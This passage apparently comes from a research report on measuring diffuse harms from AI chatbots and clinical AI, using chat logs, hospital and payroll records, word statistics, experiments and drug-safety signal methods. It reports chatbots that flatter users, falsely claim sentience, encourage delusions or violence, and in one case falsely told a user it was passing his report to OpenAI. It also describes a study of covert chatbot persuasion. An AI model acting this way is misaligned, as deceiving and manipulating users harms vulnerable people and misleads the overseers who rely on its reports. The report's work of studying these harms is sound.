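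Companies also choose what to release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents data on how much more often, and for how many more tasks, people now use the product. OpenAI's researchers also warned in an internal document that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions, but that document became public only because an employee gave it to the *New York Times*, as Faisal (2026) reports in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. Even without bad motives, a company may publish the first kind of finding more readily than the second.

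### Conversations that users donate

Users can give researchers their own records without going through the company. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had reported it. They found these people through a survey, a support group and journalists. The histories contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person.

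The researchers defined 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, and had a language model apply them to every message. They compared its labels with human labels on 560 messages. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.566, close to the 0.613 the human labellers had with each other on a related measure.

More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2 percent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest. About one time in three that a user admitted to thinking about violence, the chatbot's reply was encouraging.

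These records have two advantages over Sharma and colleagues' data. Each follows one person across many conversations, and researchers know that something went wrong, in some cases because journalists had investigated. But the records can't show how common such cases are or what caused them. The researchers excluded histories without signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. If chatbots also flatter those users in 80 percent of messages, then flattery alone doesn't explain the delusions. A collection of histories from ordinary users would help settle this, and would be much easier to assemble than another 19 cases of serious harm.

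One user's donated chat history can also show what a company might have noticed. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. For almost a month, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages in that history. When Brooks tried to report this, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review, which could easily lead a user to believe he had filed a report.

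### Access for outside researchers

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three groups run their own studies with Anthropic Insights: laboratories at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* explains the terms. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations and saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people misuse Claude, but the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

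Mistakes were hard to catch because a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and the researchers could not read the conversations to check. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some that worked there failed on Claude's data because people use Claude differently. Anthropic's own staff avoid this problem by revising their questions over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews made that impractical for the outside researchers. The programme is a useful experiment, but it is a weak form of oversight because Anthropic chose the three groups and could end it.

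Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines without an invitation from the company. It covers services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. A national regulator checks the researchers' independence and data security before passing on the request. The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental well-being, so a study of emotional dependence could qualify. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

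The Act does not clearly cover chatbots. It defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot does not do. A chatbot that searches the web could count as a search engine. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, and the Commission began to assess whether to designate it. Even if it is designated, the Act's coverage of conversations without a search would be open to dispute, and dependence or flattery would be most likely to build up in those conversations. Researchers have a stronger case when a chatbot is part of a designated platform, as Grok is on X.

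### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and many would object to a company studying those conversations, let alone outsiders. Sidhu and colleagues note that any monitoring that logs users' data raises this concern. The usual reply is that the company already holds the conversations, and that a tool like Clio lets it learn from them without staff reading each one. This is a good answer to worries about curious employees, but a less convincing one to the worry that a company or government will later use the same tool for something else. Users who fear this may stop confiding in chatbots, which would also make the data less informative.

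Published summaries can also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, with almost no wrong answers.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It also commissioned Imperial College London to audit the data from its pilot, and the testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed a weaker attacker than they did. They want formal guarantees that mathematically limit how much the published results can reveal about any one person, and they point to URANIA, a system that provides such guarantees.

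Formal privacy guarantees usually work by adding random noise to the results. Tamkin and colleagues rejected them for Clio because they are difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions, but they are much easier to apply to counts. For example, severe reality distortion potential was found in 0.076 percent of 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. If each person contributed one conversation, noise of a few cases could give strong protection, and such a count already varies by about 34 through chance. Companies could therefore regularly publish rates for agreed categories with little loss of accuracy, and restrict access to the written descriptions, which pose the greater risk.

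## What surveys, health records and economic statistics can show

A chatbot company's records end with the conversation, so they rarely show whether a user later fell ill or lost a job. Some diffuse harms involve no chatbot conversation. If doctors who work with AI become slightly worse at spotting cancer without it, their patients can't tell, and the doctors probably can't either. Such a harm shows up only when somebody measures an outcome across many people, and it is much easier to find if the measurements began before AI arrived.

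### Detection rates in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search a patient's bowel for growths called polyps, mainly adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Researchers used this rate to measure quality for years before AI, because a higher rate means fewer later cancers. AI software can now help by drawing boxes around suspicious spots on the screen.

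In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues used the rate to find out how doctors perform without the software once they are used to having it. They compared examinations performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

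The doctors could hardly have noticed this themselves. Each performed an average of about 42 of these examinations before and 34 after. With numbers that small, chance alone typically shifts one doctor's rate by about ten percentage points.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison centres without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the rate may vary with the season. The effect remained after a statistical adjustment for some of these differences, but the adjustment can't account for a trend that would have happened anyway.

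A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because a national registry already recorded this. The measure doesn't need a laboratory result.

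| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Both studies may be right, because the loss may be temporary. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

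The harm from such a fall depends on how often doctors have to work without the software. If it is nearly always on, a loss of unaided skill may harm few patients. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also found more polyps with the software than without it.

The Polish comparison needed only six months of examinations. The Norwegian trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 because each doctor aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and its results appeared a year later. Both studies would have taken longer if the researchers had first had to invent a measure and persuade hospitals to record it.

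### Chatbots in psychiatric records

Psychiatry had no such measure ready for chatbots. Hospitals record diagnoses and admissions, but they have no standard field for recording whether a chatbot encouraged a patient's delusions, so researchers have to search the notes for cases where a doctor happened to mention it.

The largest search so far is *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, which Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University in Denmark published in February 2026. The group screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness. According to PsyPost, they found 181 relevant notes about 126 patients. For 38 of these patients, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use, and 11 of the 38 had worsening delusions.

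Dividing 38 by 54,000 would not give a harm rate. Doctors in this system didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and only about 1 patient in 430 had a relevant note, which must be far below the share who used one. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", and many more may well exist. But some of the 38 patients might have got worse without a chatbot, and the study had no comparison group to show how many.

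The trend has the same problem. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a clear rise over time in notes about possibly harmful use, but Østergaard thinks that part of it probably reflects greater awareness among staff, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). The notes alone can't separate an increase in exposure from an increase in staff's tendency to report it.

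(The OECD's incident monitor filed the whole study as one entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). Its software explained that chatbot use had "directly led" to worsening conditions, which is more than the researchers could establish.)

A smaller American study did have comparison groups. For *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, which appeared in June 2026, researchers searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT". They kept 73 patients with psychosis, and three raters sorted them into groups:

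- 28 with "AI psychosis"
- 17 who had used AI in a neutral way
- 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with it

In the first group, 17 of the 28 patients (61 percent) were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. The raters judged that AI had most often amplified an existing problem rather than set one off.

If this is right, warnings aimed only at people with a known psychotic illness would miss most of those affected. But with 28 patients, the true share could be anywhere from about 42 to 76 percent. Doctors may also take a fuller history after a first psychotic episode, which would make them more likely to learn that the patient used a chatbot. First episodes also tend to happen to young people, who probably use chatbots more.

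The researchers also note that most of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a more sycophantic model, in May 2024. This is weak evidence that the model contributed to them. Most cases would probably have come after the release anyway, because more than half of the search period did and chatbot use was growing throughout.

A single detailed case can show the order of events better than a search of thousands of records. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then for personal matters, and within eight weeks believed that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed this belief. He recovered, and seven months after leaving hospital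 he had a full-time job and no symptoms. The case makes it more plausible that someone without a previous mental illness can be harmed, but a single case cannot show how often this happens.

Østergaard had already published on the subject in 2023, as Fortune (2026) notes, so more than two years passed between the published concern and the count of 38 patients. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, another case report, advises clinicians to consider asking patients which chatbots they use, how often and for what. If hospitals asked every new patient these questions, the next study would be faster, and researchers could compare users who got worse with users who didn't. Teams at the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford plan to go further by comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists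 hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. That could show whether the delusions or the heavy chatbot use came first.

### Young workers and payroll data

A person who is never hired has no dismissal to report, and usually can't know whether AI played a part. This kind of loss is visible only in employment totals, which governments and payroll firms have long tracked.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and divides the ranking into fifths.

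Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have stood at 1.10 times their starting level instead of 0.89:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

This gap of 19 percent is the study's headline figure. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 percent, because growth elsewhere made up for most of the decline, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of young people lost their jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving. Experienced workers in the same occupations, a second comparison group, showed no similar gap. An average over all ages would have hidden the pattern, since employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent overall.

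The harder question is how much of the gap AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful not to claim an answer. They report several problems with the simplest reading:

- The most exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, and about 13 of those points only undo the boom.
- Exposed jobs tend to need a degree. Controlling for education halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9. This may remove a separate problem that graduates have, or part of AI's real effect.
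- From 2022 to 2024 that gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large government survey, where it was not statistically different from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

Other economists, using online profiles and job advertisements, attribute much of the apparent AI effect to remote work, but controlling for remote work made little difference in the ADP data. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. There is fairly good evidence that young people are having trouble getting into certain office jobs, but much weaker evidence of how much AI has contributed.

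Results from other countries seem to conflict. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it saw no clear fall in total headcount (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November report by the news site Head Topics. In Canada, hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

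Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees, and each year 20 leave and it hires 20. If it cuts hiring by 10 percent, to 18, the number of young employees falls by only 2 percent after a year, which is easy to miss.

The comparison group matters too. Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs can reveal an effect of AI only if the less exposed jobs do better. When hiring falls in both, as in Canada, the natural explanation is a generally weak job market for young people. The samples also differ. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the American economy as a whole. Employers may also adopt AI faster in some countries than in others.

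Payroll data become available quickly by the standards of economics. The records ran to June 2026, and the paper came out that August. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues first described the gap in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, when it was already 15 percent by the same measure.

### Excess words in scientific papers

During the Covid pandemic, some researchers estimated its toll by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. This measure, *excess mortality*, includes deaths that no doctor had attributed to the virus. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to words in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*.

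Researchers collected 14.4 million biomedical abstracts and calculated what share contained each word in each year. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share for 2024. The word "delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than predicted, which suggests that at least 4.5 percent of abstracts had passed through a language model. For 222 rarer words combined, the excess was 11 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words gave the same figure. The researchers concluded that AI had helped to write at least 10 percent of that year's abstracts.

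This is a minimum, because many AI-assisted abstracts contain none of these words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get closer to the true figure. Let β be the share of texts written with AI, *p* the share of purely human texts that contain a word, and *r* the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it. The share of all texts that contain it, *q*, is then:

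q = (1 − β) × p + β × r

Nobody knows *r*, but it can't be more than 1, so:

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

For example, the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33 percent. The formula gives a minimum AI-assisted share of 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25 percent. With a well-chosen set of many words, nearly every AI-assisted text will contain at least one, so *r* is close to 1 and the minimum is a good estimate. By this method, 89 percent of full papers showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025.

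Most of the difference between that number and the earlier 10 percent comes from the new method and from looking at full papers instead of abstracts, so comparing them directly would overstate the increase. When Holzwarth and colleagues applied the new method to full papers from both years, they got 52 percent for 2024 and 77 percent for 2025.

These figures measure exposure to AI, not harm from it. For example, a paper that a Korean biologist translated with AI may be better than the version that would have appeared without it. To measure harm, researchers would have to apply the same method to a problem that people had counted for years, such as citations to papers that don't exist.

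The first estimate came quickly, within about two years of ChatGPT's release, because the abstracts were already in a public archive. However, it relies on a comparison with past writing, which becomes less useful every year. Human writers pick up the words AI uses often or start to avoid them, so a trend line from 2018 to 2022 becomes a less accurate guide to how people would write now without AI.

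### Experiments and repeated tests

Researchers without suitable earlier data can create a comparison group by assigning people at random. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* to study whether a chatbot can secretly steer its users' opinions, a harm that many people fear.

Researchers built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters from three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's existing view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

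The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the hidden campaign's conversations, and 40 percent of users in that group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. But among people who received the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's. A brief mention in a conversation about something else may persuade much less than a whole conversation on the subject. Even so, users in the hidden campaign group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased.

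This result is somewhat reassuring. The estimated effect of one percentage point would amount to a million votes among 100 million voters, but the confidence interval runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. The experiment covered one policy that few people feel strongly about, which probably made persuasion easier. But the instructions were deliberately restrained, participants knew they were in a study, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it. Eight weeks is also short compared with years of use.

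The experiment took five months from first enrolment to the paper, much less time than the studies of doctors and patients, partly because the researchers knew exactly what harm they were looking for. An experiment of this size would be little use for finding a harm that nobody had thought of, or one that affects 1 person in 10,000.

Researchers can measure some harms without studying a group of people. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Microsoft's Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Because the test compared each answer with the correct one, the results could come out within weeks, and anyone can ask the same questions again to see whether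 a chatbot improves.

Such a test measures the product rather than its effect on voters. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September concerned elections or voting. Nobody knows how many of those users received a wrong answer, believed it and failed to vote. The results can also depend on how the test is run. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, although the nonprofit says it got similar results on the ordinary website.

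### The disappearing comparison group

The most obvious way to look for harm is to compare people who use AI with people who don't, but this gets harder as AI spreads. In a random survey of 10,000 people, if half use AI, researchers can compare 5,000 users with 5,000 non-users. If 98 percent use it, only 200 non-users are left, and the survey would have to be about 13 times as large for the comparison to be equally precise.

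Researchers could recruit more non-users, but the few who remain will be unusual. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 authors used AI in 37 percent of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72 percent of those from elsewhere. A comparison of AI-assisted papers with the rest would therefore partly reflect differences between countries such as Britain and China.

Non-users also become exposed to AI's effects. If AI-written applications flood an employer, a letter that an applicant wrote without AI may go unread too. When AI harms users and non-users equally, comparing the two groups shows no difference, however large the harm is. Most of the societal harms that Smuha describes are of this kind.

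Other comparisons last longer:

| Comparison | Example | When nearly everyone uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after adoption | Polish colonoscopies | Works if somebody recorded the earlier period and people still do some work without AI |
| The trend before AI | Kobak and colleagues | Gets less reliable each year |
| More and less exposed jobs | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Weakens as AI reaches the less exposed jobs |
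| Two versions of a product | Velez and colleagues | Still works |
| Chatbot answers and correct answers | The voting test | Still works |

The last two still work because they don't require anyone to avoid AI. They can show that one chatbot is worse than another, but not whether people would be better off using neither.

Researchers need to collect baseline data before a technology spreads, when it is easier than reconstructing the data later. A school system that expects to introduce AI tutors next year could test its pupils' unaided writing now and repeat the same test every year. Hospitals could have doctors perform a random share of colonoscopies without AI to detect any decline in their unaided skill. If the software helps patients, those examined without it would miss that benefit, so the share should be small.

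A baseline alone can't separate AI from everything else that changes over the same period. Introducing AI in stages can. Suppose twenty hospitals want the colonoscopy software, and a lottery gives it to ten of them in January and the other ten in July. In the first ten, the detection rate without AI falls from 28 to 23 percent by June. In the other ten, which don't have the software yet, it falls from 28 to 27 percent. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect:

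(23 − 28) − (27 − 28) = −4 percentage points

The second group shows that one point of the fall would have happened anyway, which the Polish study could not show. Hospitals rarely all get new software on the same day, so choosing the order by lot needn't delay the overall rollout. But the comparison ends in July. If the loss of skill takes two years to develop, a six-month gap will miss it. A two-year gap would mean keeping a possibly useful tool from half the hospitals until it ended.

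Chatbot companies keep adding features, such as longer memory or a more affectionate voice. They could give each new feature to a random half of users a few months early, and ask both halves the same questions about sleep, mood and time spent with friends. It is too late to stagger people's first access to chatbots in this way, because ChatGPT became available to the public in November 2022.

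## How scattered reports become a statistical warning

Surveys, hospital records and payroll data can measure a harm well, but usually only after someone has decided what to measure. Doctors, users and relatives report problems all the time, including ones nobody is studying. Drug regulators have spent about sixty years learning to find warnings in these reports, and researchers are now adapting similar methods to AI.

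### Drug safety after thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It was sold in more than 50 countries and harmed an estimated 12,000 babies, about 40 percent of whom died, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to the *Lancet* suggesting that the drug caused malformations. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that about 1.5 percent of babies normally had malformations, but McBride had seen them in up to 20 percent of babies whose mothers took thalidomide. A German doctor, Lenz, raised the same suspicion at about the same time.

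One obstetrician, McBride, could notice the harm from thalidomide because the rate of birth defects had risen about thirteenfold. He would not have noticed a rise from 1.5 to 1.6 percent. Governments therefore built systems for pooling doctors' suspicions. A doctor who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient can report it without proof. In 1968 the World Health Organization began to combine reports from ten countries, and by 2019 the network had 165 members, according to *WHODrug*.

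Doctors don't report most of the cases they could. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many were in the official system. In the median study, 94 percent were missing. Serious reactions are reported only slightly more often. Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 percent, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

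Regulators can't calculate a harm rate from the number of reports, because nobody knows what percentage of cases doctors report for a new problem. If it were 6 percent, three reports would suggest about 50 cases. Regulators therefore treat a signal as a reason to investigate. Specialists check whether the reaction is already known and read the individual reports to see whether something else could explain them.

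### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug either. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) describes a simple method that doesn't need that number because it compares reports with other reports. The next table applies the method to AI assistants, using invented figures.

| | Reports of delusions | All other reports | Total |
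|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 30 (a) | 970 (b) | 1,000 |
| All other assistants | 60 (c) | 5,940 (d) | 6,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio*, or PRR, is the share of A's reports that concern delusions, divided by the same share for the others:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.03 / 0.01 = 3

Delusions make up three times as large a share of the complaints about A, but A's users aren't necessarily three times as likely to have delusions. They may have less to complain about otherwise.

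The ratio is useful because some unknowns cancel out. If A gains ten times as many users, or its users become twice as willing to report every kind of problem, all of A's counts grow by the same factor and the ratio stays at 3.

Small numbers can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts also require a minimum amount of evidence. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of these methods, gives the usual thresholds:

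- a PRR of at least 2
- a chi-square value of at least 4
- at least three reports of the problem with that product

Chi-square measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the product and the problem were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in 20. The example's value is about 25, so it passes easily. A common alternative replaces the first two conditions with the single requirement that the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio lie entirely above 1. In the example, the interval runs from 1.9 to 4.6. If A had only 100 reports, three of them about delusions, the ratio would still be 3, but chi-square would be about 2 and the interval would include 1, so A would not trigger a warning under either rule.

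Evans and colleagues tried their method on the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's system for reporting drug reactions. The method produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. They found that 70 percent were reactions doctors already knew about, 13 percent probably came from the patient's underlying disease, and 17 percent, or about 80, needed further evaluation. The high share of known reactions is reassuring because it means the ratio mostly picks up real effects, but it doesn't show how many real effects the ratio missed.

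### Publicity and shared harms

News coverage can distort the ratio. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) lists publicity about unfounded safety concerns among the reasons reports may increase when a medicine has become no more dangerous. General publicity about a product distorts the ratio less, since it tends to bring in complaints of every kind. But stories about chatbots often concern one product and one harm. If a story about A and delusions prompts 60 more people to report delusions, A will have 90 such reports among 1,060, and its ratio will rise from 3 to 8.5 even though A has become no more harmful.

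Changes in other complaints about A can also change the ratio. If A's maker fixes a billing fault and those other complaints fall by half, the ratio nearly doubles, to 5.8.

The ratio's worst weakness for detecting diffuse harm from AI is that it can miss a harm that all the products share. As the European Medicines Agency explains, the ratio works only if most of the other products don't cause the problem. That is a fair assumption for a database of medicines, which covers everything from antibiotics to blood pressure pills, but a poor one for chatbots, which companies build in similar ways and often tune to give answers that users like. If flattery causes delusions on every assistant, and delusions make up 3 percent of the reports about each, the ratio is 1. It is still 1 if the problem gets worse and delusions rise to 9 percent of the reports about each. An assistant at 3 percent would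 even look unusually safe if its rivals were at 5 percent.

Analysts could compare reports about chatbots with reports about products such as search engines or video games, but people use those for different purposes and complain about different things. They could also compare this year's chatbot reports with last year's. The European Medicines Agency suggests watching for such changes over time, but warns that growing use and publicity also cause them, and that researchers have done little to test how well this method works. For a shared harm, measuring its rate directly, as tolerance-based monitoring would, is safer.

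### Comparing who reports with who was exposed

A harm common to every product may still affect some groups of users more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find those groups from reports about a single system. For each group, such as women over 65, the method compares the group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed to the system.

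Suppose teenagers are 10 percent of a chatbot's users but file 40 percent of the reports of distress, four times their share. Perhaps the chatbot harms them more often, or perhaps their parents are quicker to report. Dai and colleagues show that an analyst can still draw a conclusion by putting a limit on the second possibility. If a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of users, and it files at most *b* times as many reports per case of harm as the average, then:

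relative risk ≥ β / b

The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If teenagers file at most twice as many reports per case as other users do on average (*b* = 2), their relative risk is at least 4/2, or 2. The limit *b* is an assumption, because we can't determine it from the reports.

Analysts will want to repeat the comparison whenever new reports come in, but each repeat raises the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if analysts run it once. If they run it at 20 evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25 percent. With daily checks over several years, a false alarm becomes very likely.

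A *sequential test* avoids this by setting a threshold that holds however often anyone looks. The version that worked best for Dai and colleagues resembles a series of bets. An analyst who wants to know whether teenagers file more than 20 percent of reports, twice their share of users, starts with an imaginary $1. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.8 whenever a teenager files a report and by 0.8 whenever anyone else does. If teenagers file exactly 20 percent of reports, the average multiplier is:

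0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

The bet is then fair, so the money isn't expected to grow. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of such a bet *ever* turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. An analyst who follows 29 groups with a separate bet on each, and raises an alarm only at $290, therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of any false alarm, even if the monitoring never stops. If teenagers really file 40 percent of reports, the money grows by about 11 percent per report and reaches $290 after roughly 56 reports. (The real test also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes along.)

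Dai and colleagues replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any group that accounted for more than twice its share of reports. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, two days before the authorities allowed the vaccine for ages 12 to 15. Both groups do have a higher risk. When the threshold was raised to three times a group's share, the test still flagged the young men after only 80 reports.

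This is impressive, but the researchers already knew which condition to look for. They suggest that doctors' published case studies from early 2021 could have prompted a database administrator to look at myocarditis. That is plausible, but somebody else then has to find the harm before the test can show who suffers from it.

The second trial used 2019 data on American mortgages, in which journalists had earlier found racial disparities. Dai and colleagues wanted to find groups whose members were unusually likely to be refused a loan despite healthy levels of debt. No applicants had filed reports, so the researchers simulated reports in three ways. The table shows average results over 100 runs, in which they searched 115 groups for any with more than 1.6 times its expected share of reports. The faster test's guarantee against false alarms holds only approximately.

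| Who reports | Reports needed, betting test | True relative risk of group found | Reports needed, faster test | True relative risk of group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy debts | 4,157 | 1.82 | 886 | 1.68 |
| Everyone refused | 2,714 | 1.75 | 586 | 1.69 |
| Mostly applicants with heavy debts | 1,688 | 1.71 | 271 | 1.05 |

In the last row, most reports come from people whom a lender had an obvious reason to refuse. The faster test raised an alarm after only 271 of them, but on average the group it found was hardly worse off than anyone else. The betting test took six times as long and found a group with a real disadvantage. (Even that isn't proof of discrimination, since lenders also consider things other than debt.)

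Applying this method to chatbots would require data that few people outside the companies have. An analyst would need to know what share of users belongs to each group, and the reports would have to record the same characteristics. Age and sex might be available, but loneliness or a history of psychosis probably wouldn't be. The method would also miss a harm that falls equally on every group, because no group would have more than its share of reports.

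### Estimating whether a harm is growing

Neither method shows whether a harm is becoming more common. Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate this from public data, even when reports are scarce. They begin by writing a *monitoring question* with four parts, which forces the analyst to say exactly what to count. This is their question about chatbots and self-harm:

| Part | In this case |
|---|---|
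| Subject | Conversations between American users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages the thoughts or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | One calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025 |

The analyst then estimates exposure and total harm for each year, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank evidence in four tiers:

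1. *Direct measurement*, such as official crash reports.
2. *Proxies*, meaning several partial sources that the analyst combines.
3. *Expert judgement* of a plausible range.
4. *Abstention*, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The self-harm estimate belongs in the second tier because no source counts these conversations directly. Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18 percent were American, and scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of traffic to chatbot websites. This gave 34 million weekly chatbot users in the United States in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied each month's figure by 0.15 percent, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show possible suicidal planning or intent.

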